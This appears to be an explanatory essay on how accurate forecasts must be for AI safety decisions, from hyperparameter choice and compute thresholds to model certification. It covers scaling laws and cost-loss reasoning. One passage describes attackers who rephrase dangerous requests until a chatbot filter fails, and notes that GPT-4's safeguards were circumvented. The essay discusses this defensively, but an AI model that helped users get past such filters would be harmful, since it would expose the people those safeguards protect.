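# How Accurate Predictions Must Be for Different AI Safety Decisions

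## The four decisions and the predictions behind them

AI developers and regulators make many safety decisions before they can observe what they are deciding about. A company chooses the settings of a training run before the run starts. A legislature sets the amount of computation at which its rules begin to apply, and it may be years before any model reaches that amount. These decisions rest on predictions about training, the process that produces an AI model, and the predictions vary greatly in quality. Engineers can predict some quantities by extending smooth curves, but other quantities have surprised nearly everyone. How accurate a prediction must be depends on the decision it informs, so it helps to know first how a model is made and at which points someone has to make a decision.

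### How developers make a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the actual next token.

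Pretraining loss is the model's average error at this game on text it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the model reads the first three words, its loss on the next word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of one half gives 0.69, one fifth gives 1.61, and certainty gives 0. The pretraining loss is the average of these values over every position, and lower is better. It is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which is why Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, can treat the two as equivalent.

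A loss figure means little unless the reader knows what text it was measured on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses loss figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. OpenAI measured all 13 on one fixed set of code from its own codebase, so the figures can be compared with each other but not usefully with a loss measured on web pages.

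Before pretraining begins, engineers choose the hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust. The best known is the learning rate, which controls the size of each nudge to the parameters. Others include the number of layers and the batch size, which is how much text the network processes between nudges. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that Chinchilla, a model DeepMind trained in 2022, had 80 layers, a maximum learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size that doubled from 1.5 million to 3 million tokens midway through training. The size of the model and the amount of training text are also hyperparameters, and they are the most expensive ones.

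A model's size and the amount of text it is trained on determine its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual approximation is six operations per parameter per token, with two to pass the token through the network and four to work out how the parameter should change. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

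A freshly pretrained model does little more than continue the text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks by itself. Developers typically train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as honest, harmless assistants. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

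Capability, meaning what a model can do, therefore has to be measured separately. In an evaluation, testers give the model tasks and score the results. Loss roughly predicts the average score across tasks, but it is a poor guide to the score on any one task. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size, and scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects. But in college mathematics it scored 32% against Gopher's 37%. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern more generally, with averages following smooth curves as models grow while performance on single tasks may improve, level off or get worse.

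### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or some other measure, to the size of the model, the amount of data or the training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues used this one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since no one can always guess the next word of a text. The second term is the loss added by using a network of limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the loss added by training on limited text for a limited number of steps, and it shrinks as D grows. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink. To find the five constants, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, most of them far smaller than Chinchilla and the largest with a little over 16 billion parameters. They then chose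 the values that best fit the losses they had recorded.

They published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Putting in Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

- size penalty: 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083
- data penalty: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163
- predicted loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven for the correct token. Most of that loss is E, which training cannot remove, so the developer can reduce only the remaining 0.25. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher, which used a similar amount of compute but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues reached that conclusion by this method and two others, then trained Chinchilla to check it. The smaller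 Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every task they tried. Chinchilla was more than four times the size of any model in the fit, so the prediction was an extrapolation.

The 2022 constants are now out of date. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the formula with those constants fitted them badly. This was partly because the constants had been rounded (β from 0.2849 to 0.28) and partly because the fitting software had stopped before it reached the best answer. The result of the worked example changes from 1.94 to about 1.92 with the unrounded constants, and to about 1.97 with the refitted ones.

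All three answers lie within 3% of each other, so any of them would do for someone who only wants to know roughly what loss Chinchilla will reach. But the same small error in the curve can matter a lot to someone deciding how to split a compute budget between model size and training text. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the 2022 fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter, and the corrected fit about 20.

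Twenty tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users has reason to train a smaller model for longer, because each answer then costs less to produce. The fitting method has lasted better than the constants, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still describes it as widely used.

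### Who decides, and on what prediction

The earliest decision in a model's life is which hyperparameters to use, and the developer's own engineers make it. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a developer can typically train a model of the largest size only once, so the engineers experiment on small models and use the results to predict which settings will work best in the much larger run. A wrong prediction wastes money and produces a weaker model. For example, developers usually lower the learning rate during a run on a schedule set beforehand. When Hoffmann and colleagues used a schedule more than 25% longer than the run, performance got noticeably worse. This is the least obvious safety decision of the four, since a mistake mostly harms the company that made it.

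Legislators and regulators set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a law or policy attaches duties to a model, such as reporting or testing. Companies can set similar thresholds for themselves, and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes pretraining loss as a measure that rival developers could share for this purpose. Whoever sets a threshold has to predict how danger rises with the measured quantity in models that nobody has designed yet, built by methods the rule-maker may never see. A threshold that is too low burdens harmless projects, and one that is too high lets a dangerous model through unexamined. Even a well-placed threshold can measure the wrong thing. For example, a rule based only on pretraining loss would have treated GPT-4o and o3 the same. These mistakes can persist for a long time because laws change more slowly than training methods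 do.

The company's leadership decides whether to start a large training run and, later, whether to let it continue. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But the leadership also has to judge what that particular model will be able to do after post-training, and whether staff could keep it secure and supervised. Capability forecasts can miss badly. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score by June 2023 would be 63.4%, but Chinchilla had already scored 67.6% in March 2022.

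If a company overestimates how capable its next model will be, it loses time or cancels a project it could safely have run. Underestimating the model may leave the company unprepared for what it has built, which somebody could steal or misuse before the company even considers releasing it. The company has chances to correct an underestimate during training, because staff can test intermediate versions of the model and stop the run.

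Certification is the judgement, backed by stated evidence, that a model is safe enough to release for a given use. The developer usually makes it, sometimes with outside testers or a government agency. The model already exists by then, so testers can measure its loss and test scores instead of forecasting them. They still have to predict how it will behave among a great many users, in situations no tester thought of, when some of those users are trying to make it misbehave. Loss helps little with this prediction. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 pieces of text from Chinchilla and had an automatic classifier rate their toxicity. The average score was 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference even though the two models differed clearly in how well they predicted text. A mistaken certification harms people outside the company, and a developer cannot recall model parameters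 it has published for download.

### Partial empirical understanding and mature theory

Most of what people know about how large models train is partial empirical understanding, meaning that researchers have measured regularities and can extrapolate them, but have no theory that explains them or predicts where they stop. The scaling law is the standard example. Its constants come from a fit, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody yet knows why loss falls as a power law or what determines the exponents. The formula also doesn't show where it stops being accurate. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best model size bent away from the expected straight line at high compute budgets. Without a theory of the bend, they could only warn that they might still be overestimating how big the largest models should be.

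A mature theory would supply the explanation and the limits. Simon and colleagues argue that one is emerging and call it learning mechanics, after the branches of physics called mechanics. It would start from what defines a training run (the network's architecture, the data, the task and the parameter update rule) and derive quantitative predictions that experiments could refute. They want the theory to state where it breaks down, as physics textbooks state the range in which a law holds.

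Learning mechanics aims mainly to predict coarse aggregate statistics, such as a loss averaged over many pieces of text, and leaves out most of the detail. It also favours accurate predictions of the average case over rigorous bounds on the worst case. That suits an engineer choosing a learning rate, but someone certifying a model may care far more about a rare and terrible answer than about the typical one. Simon and colleagues nonetheless hope that the theory will provide foundations for safety work, though they acknowledge that many people doubt such a theory is possible or worth the effort.

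There are useful intermediate steps between an unexplained curve and a complete theory. Physicists used Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Ohm's law of electrical resistance before anyone could derive them from deeper principles. Deep learning already has what Simon and colleagues call "local theories", which help engineers by explaining one part of the process, such as how the learning rate should change as a network gets wider.

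Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measure progress by what researchers can do at three levels of difficulty. Predicting training means forecasting a property of the model from its training setup, before the run ends and ideally before it starts. Intervening in training means recognising during a run that it is heading towards an undesirable result, and redirecting it. Designing training means choosing the desired properties in advance and constructing a procedure that reliably produces them. Each level requires everything the previous one does, and more. Prediction is already routine for pretraining loss, but Biderman and colleagues regard it as largely an open problem for capabilities, biases and the behaviours that matter to safety.

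Biderman and colleagues also distinguish these abilities from understanding. Researchers could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what drives it, and could in principle find a recipe that works by searching through enough configurations. They argue that this would not be good enough for a science of AI, but a person with a decision to make may need less. They also say that, long before there is a complete theory, a reliable prediction can save a failed run and a timely intervention can keep a harmful behaviour from taking hold. However, a curve without an explanation can fail without warning, and the four decisions differ in how much harm such a failure would do, who would bear it and whether anyone could undo it. For which of them is partial empirical understanding enough?

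## When a prediction is reliable enough to act on

Whether partial understanding is enough for a decision depends partly on what people mean by a reliable prediction. They can mean at least five different things, and a forecast can be reliable in one sense but not another. A developer can therefore show that its forecasts are reliable in one sense without informing a regulator about the sense it cares about.

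### Five meanings of "reliable"

The most familiar kind of reliability is a small average error, such as when a company forecasts the pretraining loss of twenty models and misses by 1% on average. But an average can hide very large errors in rare cases. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models have recently matched or beaten physics-based models on overall skill. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) cites a study in which the physics-based models did better on record-breaking extremes. These extremes are rare, so poor forecasts of them barely affect the average.

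Calibration means that events given a probability of p happen in a fraction p of cases. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Almeida and colleagues built an ensemble, a set of forecasts of the same weather, each with slightly different random disturbances. The spread of the set shows how uncertain the forecast is. In a calibrated ensemble, the spread matches the actual error, so the ratio of the two is 1. One day ahead, the ratio was 1.03 for their ensemble and 1.24 for the one run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Their ensemble therefore gave users a better idea of how wrong the forecast might be, even though it did 71% worse on a standard error score for probability forecasts.

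Correct ranking means placing the riskier case above the safer one. Suppose an analyst gives three models a 10%, 20% and 40% chance of helping someone break into a bank's network, when the true chances are 1%, 2% and 4%. A laboratory with only one testing team would still send it to the riskiest model, even though every probability is ten times too high. Forecasts can also be calibrated but fail to rank cases. *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a World Meteorological Organization guide to checking forecasts against outcomes, uses a made-up year in which rain fell on 105 of 365 days. Someone who forecast a 29% chance of rain every day that year would have been calibrated but would not have distinguished wet days from dry ones.

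An upper bound is trustworthy if the outcome exceeds it no more often than the forecaster states. "London will stay below 45°C tomorrow" is an excellent bound, even though it is useless for predicting the temperature. Engineers often work with bounds on the frequency of failure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet that flies ten million hours a year and just meets that limit would have an average of one such failure per century.

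A worst-case guarantee allows no exceptions within its stated conditions. A chatbot's developer can guarantee that no answer will exceed 1,000 words, even if a user tries hard to get a longer one, because ordinary software can cut off anything over the limit. But this guarantee doesn't help predict how long a typical answer will be or whether an answer will be true.

### The break-even rule

Which of these properties someone needs depends on the decision, and the simplest decision is whether to take a precaution. Suppose the precaution costs C and completely averts a harm L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Anyone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Anyone who skips it pays L with probability p, which is pL on average. The precaution is the cheaper choice when

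C < pL, or equivalently p > C/L

C/L is the break-even probability in what meteorologists call the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather-forecasting system, credits the model to a 1952 work by Thompson.

If a company could spend $10 million to protect a new model from a theft that would do $1 billion of damage, the protection would break even at a 1% chance of theft. At a 3% chance, the expected damage is $30 million, so the protection saves a net $20 million on average. At a 0.4% chance, the expected damage is only $4 million, so the protection loses $6 million on average. If the protection would avert only half the damage, the break-even probability rises to 2%.

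The company only needs to know whether p is above or below 1%. If a forecaster says 5% and the truth is 30%, the forecast is badly wrong, but the company still makes the right choice. A much smaller error can lead to the wrong choice if it crosses 1%, as when the forecaster says 0.8% and the truth is 1.5%. Even then, the mistake costs only $5 million on average, because the two options have nearly the same expected cost when p is near 1%.

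A forecast therefore has value only if it can move p across the threshold. Suppose the company starts from an estimate of 2%, so it intends to pay for the protection. A study that will revise the estimate to either 1.2% or 2.8%, with equal likelihood, is worthless for this decision, however careful it is, because the company will pay in both cases. A more informative study might revise the estimate to either 0.2% or 3.8%, again with equal likelihood. The company would still pay the $10 million at 3.8%, but at 0.2% it would skip the protection and accept expected damage of $2 million. The average is $6 million, so this study saves an average of $4 million, and the company should not pay more than that for it.

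### Forecast quality and forecast value

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three ways a weather forecast can be good. Consistency is agreement between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is agreement between the forecast and what happens. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions.

A forecast's accuracy can be a poor guide to its usefulness. The WMO guide gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but helps nobody. A model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but over the wrong towns will score badly on most standard measures, but it may still be very useful to a forecaster who has to warn the public.

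The guide's made-up year of rain forecasts shows that a forecast's value depends on who uses it. The forecasts were right 83% of the time. Rain fell on 82 of the 120 days when they predicted rain (68%) and on 23 of the 245 days when they predicted dry weather (9%). They save money for a builder whose break-even probability is 30%, who should cover the site only when rain is forecast. They don't help a wedding organiser with a break-even of 5%, who should hire a tent every day because the chance of rain is 9% even after a dry forecast. They also don't help someone with a break-even of 80%, who should never take precautions because the chance of rain is only 68% even when rain is forecast.

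In most AI safety decisions, the precaution is a small burden compared with the harm it guards against. A forecast is valuable for such decisions when it reliably puts the probability of harm below a small threshold, so that the precaution can be skipped. A forecaster's overall accuracy may be a poor guide to whether it can do this. Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Assessing The Real-World Economic Value Of Weather Forecasts*, compared two ECMWF systems, one based on physics and the other on AI. In some southern European cities, the physics-based system caught more of the dangerous events and suited users whose protection was cheap relative to the possible loss, while the AI system gave fewer false alarms and suited users whose protection was expensive.

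Standard scores can hide such differences. The Brier skill score, a common summary, is based on the squared difference between each forecast probability and what happened. Richardson, in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, explains that it equals the average value of the forecasts to a population of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only one in a hundred of those users has a break-even probability below 1%, so forecasts can fail that group with little effect on the score. Richardson adds that the score hardly improves once an ensemble has more than 30 to 50 members, while users with low ratios can gain a lot from a much larger one. A larger ensemble helps them because a forecaster who simply counts how many of 50 runs produce a storm can report 0% or 2% but nothing in between, and so cannot tell whether the probability is above or below 1%.

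A developer can't assume that improving one measure of a prediction's quality will always make it more useful. *What is a good forecast* reports that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value may not always rise with quality when only one aspect of quality is considered.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and the cost of being wrong

At almost the same time as Thompson, philosophers of science were arguing about whether a scientist can decide that evidence is sufficient without considering the consequences of a mistake. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this is impossible. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be ethically. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their scientific work. In *On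 the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, Audi (1982) recounts one of Rudner's examples, the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient. People rightly want more evidence for that than for most claims.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that the stakes should affect the decision but denied that the scientist has to make it. Suppose tests show that a batch of polio vaccine is very probably free of live virus. That probability may be high enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but too low for a doctor inoculating children. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis that the batch is safe, the doctor may take too large a risk. If the scientist applies the doctor's stricter standard and rejects it, the vet throws away vaccine that was good enough for the monkeys. Jeffrey therefore proposed that scientists report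 the probability and let each user weigh it against what they have at stake. In the break-even rule, this means the forecaster supplies p and the decision-maker supplies C and L.

Rudner had anticipated this in the 1953 paper, arguing that to determine that the probability is p is already to accept the hypothesis that it is p. The scientist must still decide when the evidence for that number is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for this view. Jeffrey also admitted that the proposal looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks on electrodynamics present Maxwell's equations without assigning them a probability.

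Other critics thought scientists could still accept hypotheses without making ethical judgements. Isaac Levi argued in 1960 that someone can accept a hypothesis with no practical aim in mind. Audi similarly thinks a scientist can choose a standard of evidence beforehand, accept by that standard that a drug is harmless, and still refuse to support its general use. But many people who forecast AI risks do so to advise on decisions, and Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

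Rudner's reply matters in practice when an evaluator reports only one estimate of a risk. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk of theft is 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is 5%. The average is 1.4%, so the company in the earlier example should pay for protection. If the evaluator reports only the likelier figure of 0.5%, the company will not pay. The evaluator has then made the company's decision for it by leaving out a number that seemed too speculative to print. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy's view that ignoring uncertainty generally causes "the largest possible reduction in quality and value". Jeffrey's division of labour works tolerably well if forecasters report the whole range, but someone still has to judge when to stop gathering evidence, and nobody can do that sensibly without some idea of the stakes.

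### What raises or lowers the requirement

The break-even rule treats a harm as something that either happens or doesn't, but in many decisions the harm grows with the size of the error. If it grows with the square of the error, halving the error cuts the harm to a quarter, and small errors do almost no harm. Many training settings behave this way near their best value, so engineers can choose them from rough predictions. Other harms begin suddenly at a threshold. If a bridge collapses above 40 tonnes, a 2-tonne error in weighing a lorry is harmless at 20 tonnes and disastrous at 39. People who face such a threshold need a safety margin that allows for the error of the forecast.

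False alarms and missed events also rarely cost the same. In the theft example, a false alarm wastes $10 million, while a missed theft costs $990 million more than the precaution would have. The company should therefore accept up to 99 false alarms for every theft it prevents. Suppose instead that the forecast is a quantity, such as a test score, and each point of underestimate costs 99 times as much as each point of overestimate. The company should then plan for the score that the actual score has only a 1% chance of exceeding. For the same reason, the WMO guide accepts deliberate overforecasting of events that are very costly to miss, such as fog at airports.

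Someone who mainly fears a ruinous total loss may want to accept even more false alarms. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a month of daily forecasts for a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. Accepting warnings on about 8% of harmless days gives the user the lowest average loss, but accepting them on about 23% best limits the damage in unusually bad months. At the higher rate, according to Stephenson's formulas, the user protects against about 75% of the events instead of 47%. But the average loss rises from 81% to 99% of what it would be without warnings, which eliminates nearly all of the average saving.

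All these figures assume that a wrong decision is final. Suppose the company has a 90% chance of detecting an intruder before any data leaves, and that cleaning up then costs $20 million. The expected cost of an intrusion falls from $1 billion to $118 million (90% of $20 million plus 10% of $1 billion). The break-even probability rises from 1% to about 8.5%, so a much less accurate forecast is enough. If the company would detect only half of all intrusions in time, the break-even is about 2%. Being able to reverse a decision therefore lowers the accuracy required only to the extent that someone notices the problem in time.

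Fast feedback also lets people check whether a forecaster is accurate. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of forecasts with the next day's weather. Forecasts of rare events take many cases to check, even when feedback is fast. If someone issues a hundred forecasts of 1% and the true rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the events will occur. If the true rate is 3%, there is still a 5% chance of seeing none, so a hundred cases without an event are weak evidence that the forecasts were right. A company that trains two large models a year would need 50 years to collect a hundred cases.

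A prediction must be much more reliable when someone gains by defeating it. Suppose a filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot fails on one phrasing in 10,000. A user who makes a dangerous request by accident has a one in 10,000 chance of getting through. An attacker who tries 10,000 phrasings at random has a 63% chance, and one who learns from each refusal will do better. Chan points out in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* that users often find prompts no evaluator tried, and that people got around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 shortly after its release. Against such users, the developer needs a bound on the failure rate that holds for the inputs an attacker would choose, or else a guarantee.

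Minimax, a decision rule proposed by the statistician Abraham Wald, suits this situation. Under it, a person picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey objected that minimax treats Nature as a malevolent opponent who arranges the facts to hurt the person deciding. That objection is fair for decisions about polio vaccine or the weather, but much weaker for decisions about a thief, who really is looking for the company's weakest point. Jeffrey allowed that maximum caution is sometimes wise but knew of no account of when it is. The presence of an intelligent opponent seems a reasonable starting point for such an account.

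### When the harm is enormous

If the harm is $10 trillion and the precaution still costs $10 million, the break-even probability falls to one in a million. Nobody can show that the chance of a kind of disaster that has never happened is below one in a million, so no realistic forecast will bring p below that threshold. Under the rule, the company should pay for the precaution without waiting for a forecast, as people do when they buy smoke alarms. ECMWF likewise advises people who know only how common an event is to always protect themselves if protection is cheap enough.

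Almost any precaution passes a test that weighs its expected benefit against its cost. Jeffrey illustrates this reasoning with an example from Plato, in which Socrates defends the search for knowledge even if it will probably fail. If knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort of looking for it, the search is worthwhile at a probability of 0.001. Jeffrey compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence justifies living as a believer. A company could use the same reasoning to justify ten thousand $10 million precautions, costing $100 billion in total, without asking whether any of them worked.

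The rule survives if the company applies it to what the precaution changes. If a precaution lowers the probability of harm from p to q, it is worth taking when

(p − q) × L > C

A useless precaution leaves p and q equal, so it is not worth taking however large L is. Some precautions may even make q larger than p. For example, a careful laboratory that delays its training run might let a less careful rival reach the same capability first, and then a larger L makes the delay look worse. So when C/L is near zero, the company gains little from a more precise estimate of p. It should instead investigate whether the precaution reduces the danger at all, which it can often do with ordinary tests.

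Catastrophes also tend to be rare, which weakens the case for acting. Stephenson considers an event that becomes vanishingly rare while the possible loss stays finite. Its probability eventually falls below C/L, and never acting then leads to a lower average loss than always acting. At that point, a warning system can reduce the average loss only if it issues warnings far less often than the events occur. An argument for or against acting therefore needs to consider both the size of the harm and its probability.

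There are reasons not to rely on the cost-loss model alone. Richardson notes in *Predictability and economic value* that it assumes people can put a number on every consequence and do not mind risk as such. Few people think about the deaths of millions in that way. Industries that can cause mass casualties often set fixed limits instead. Koessler and colleagues report that the UK nuclear industry treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. They favor similar limits for AI in principle, but consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine decisions alone. They also worry that a limit would encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend using acceptable-risk figures to help set limits on capabilities, and basing most decisions on those capabilities,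 which testers can measure more easily.

### Scoring predictions recorded in advance

Anyone relying on a forecaster needs evidence of how good the forecaster is, and explanations offered after the event are poor evidence. Chan, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposes that developers and regulators test forecasters directly. In a prediction evaluation, a developer runs some tests on a model and then predicts the results of different tests before anyone has run them.

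Chan describes how a regulator might test a developer's predictions if releasing a risky model required the regulator's approval. The developer submits the model with its test results, and the regulator prepares new tests of the same general kind with more varied inputs. The developer receives a detailed description of each new test but works in a monitored setting where it can't run them. It predicts whether the model will succeed on each test, and the regulator compares those predictions with what the model does. If the developer does little better than chance, it probably doesn't understand how its results carry over to new situations. The regulator might then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

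"Better than chance" is a weak standard. If a model passes 90% of the tests, someone who answers yes every time will be right 90% of the time. Chan suggests a better comparison, with a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size and training compute. Asking for probabilities, instead of the yes-or-no answers in Chan's example, would also help. A regulator could score them by the squared gap between the probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the model succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Lower is better, so confident forecasts score well on average only if they are usually right. The regulator could also check whether the tests that the developer rated at 10% came out positive a tenth of the time, which anyone using the break-even rule needs to know.

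Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a developer gets 180 of 190 predictions right about everyday programming tasks, and 5 of 10 right about cyberattacks. Its overall accuracy is 92.5%, but its predictions about cyberattacks are no better than coin tosses. The WMO guide warns of this problem in weather records, where many uneventful days can make forecasters look more skilful than they are. Chan suggests that evaluations should perhaps target specific dangerous uses, because understanding of one use may not transfer to another.

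Underestimating a dangerous capability usually does more harm than overestimating it, so a regulator might penalise underestimates more heavily. But as Chan recognises, developers could then protect themselves by overestimating everything. To discourage this, the regulator could grade the reasoning along with the numbers, or look for developers who repeatedly overestimate.

Chan is unsure that making predictions is worth the effort, since a developer could run more tests instead. More tests help, but users will always put a model in situations that nobody tested, and a record of successful predictions is some evidence that the developer can reason about those situations. The developer can also use this record to measure average error, calibration and ranking. A few hundred scored predictions can't establish a bound of one in a million, and no number of predictions can provide a guarantee.

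### One forecast, three decisions

Consider a hypothetical developer about to train a model that it expects to score 60 on a test of skill at cyberattacks. The errors in its past forecasts have followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The developer considers a score above 70 dangerous, which is two standard deviations above the forecast and so has about a 2.3% chance of occurring. It is considering three precautions before training starts: booking outside specialists now to avoid an expensive delay if the model turns out to need them, improving its security, and refusing a partner's request for a binding promise to publish the model's parameters.

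| Precaution | Cost | Harm averted | Break-even probability | Choice at 2.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book specialists early | $300,000 | $3 million | 10% | Don't book |
| Improve security | $10 million | $1 billion | 1% | Improve it |
| Refuse to promise publication | $10 million | $100 billion | 0.01% | Refuse |

The expected score is 60, and booking early would make sense only if it were about 64 or higher, so the developer can skip the booking with some confidence. The security decision is closer to its threshold. If the expected score were 58, the chance of danger would fall below 1% and the developer could save its money, so a more accurate forecast would help with this decision.

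The developer could safely make the promise only if the chance of danger were below 0.01%. If its errors follow a bell curve, an expected score of 51 is low enough. But the developer knows the shape of its errors only from ordinary cases, and they might instead follow a curve with the same standard deviation and somewhat heavier tails, such as Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. That would hardly affect the security decision, since the chance of passing 70 from an expected score of 60 would rise only from 2.3% to 2.5%. But from an expected score of 51, the chance would be about 0.2%, more than twenty times the break-even. The developer would need a record of thousands of forecasts to tell the two curves apart that far from the centre, and nobody has trained that many frontier models.

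## Choosing training hyperparameters

Choosing hyperparameters requires less accurate predictions than the other three decisions. An engineer who sets the learning rate 10% too high or too low usually still gets a model almost as good as the best possible one.

### Why small errors are cheap

Suppose an engineer trains the same model several times, changing only the learning rate η, and plots the final loss against it. The plot is roughly U-shaped. If η* is the best learning rate and L* is the loss it produces, then near the bottom of the U

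L(η) ≈ L* + (H/2)(ln η − ln η*)²

The term is squared because, close to any point, a smooth curve is approximately a straight line plus a correction that grows with the square of the distance from that point. At the bottom of the U the line is flat, so only the correction matters. H measures how sharply the curve bends there. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) measures the distance in logarithms because this makes the two sides of the U more alike.

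Because of the square, halving the error cuts its cost to a quarter. Take H = 0.04, a fairly pessimistic value for the 707-million-parameter language model that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*:

- 10% too high: 0.02 × (ln 1.1)² = 0.02 × 0.0091 ≈ 0.0002
- twice too high: 0.02 × (ln 2)² = 0.02 × 0.48 ≈ 0.0096

The twofold error raises the loss about 50 times as much as the 10% error does, but the increase is still tolerable. Under the scaling law, Gopher's loss was about 0.05 higher than Chinchilla's, so a twofold error would undo about a fifth of Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher.

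Small differences in loss can be expensive. Yang and colleagues calculated how much longer a model with the wrong learning rate would have to train to match one with the best rate. A rate roughly half the best one raised the loss by only 0.0066, but making up the difference would have taken 17% more compute, or $17 million on a $100 million run. A rate less than 20% too low would have required 1.2% more compute.

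Engineers can also locate the bottom of the U from very few runs. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes experiments with a training method that rescales each matrix of parameters to a fixed size after every update, so that only its direction changes. For each of several amounts of text, from 10 billion to 166 billion tokens, the researchers trained a 208-million-parameter model at eight learning rates and fitted a parabola to the results. They then refitted the parabola to every subset of the eight. With three learning rates, the average error, depending on the amount of text, was 3.7–8.1% for the best learning rate but only 0.03–0.14% for the lowest loss.

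Those loss figures are errors in estimating the bottom of the U. Training at the wrong rate also raises the loss, but that increase would be small too. In another of the study's experiments, a rate 25% above the best one raised the loss by 0.023. By the square rule, an 8% error would raise it by about 0.003, or 0.1%. However, this U is more than twenty times as sharp as the one in the worked example, so engineers need to measure H for their own training method.

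### How settings transfer from small models to large ones

Since a developer can usually afford only one full-size run, engineers tune a small model and use its settings for the large one. Copying the learning rate unchanged often fails. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) reports that under standard rules the best rate shifted as models got wider, meaning that each layer passed more numbers to the next, so a rate tuned on a model with 0.6 billion parameters did not suit larger ones.

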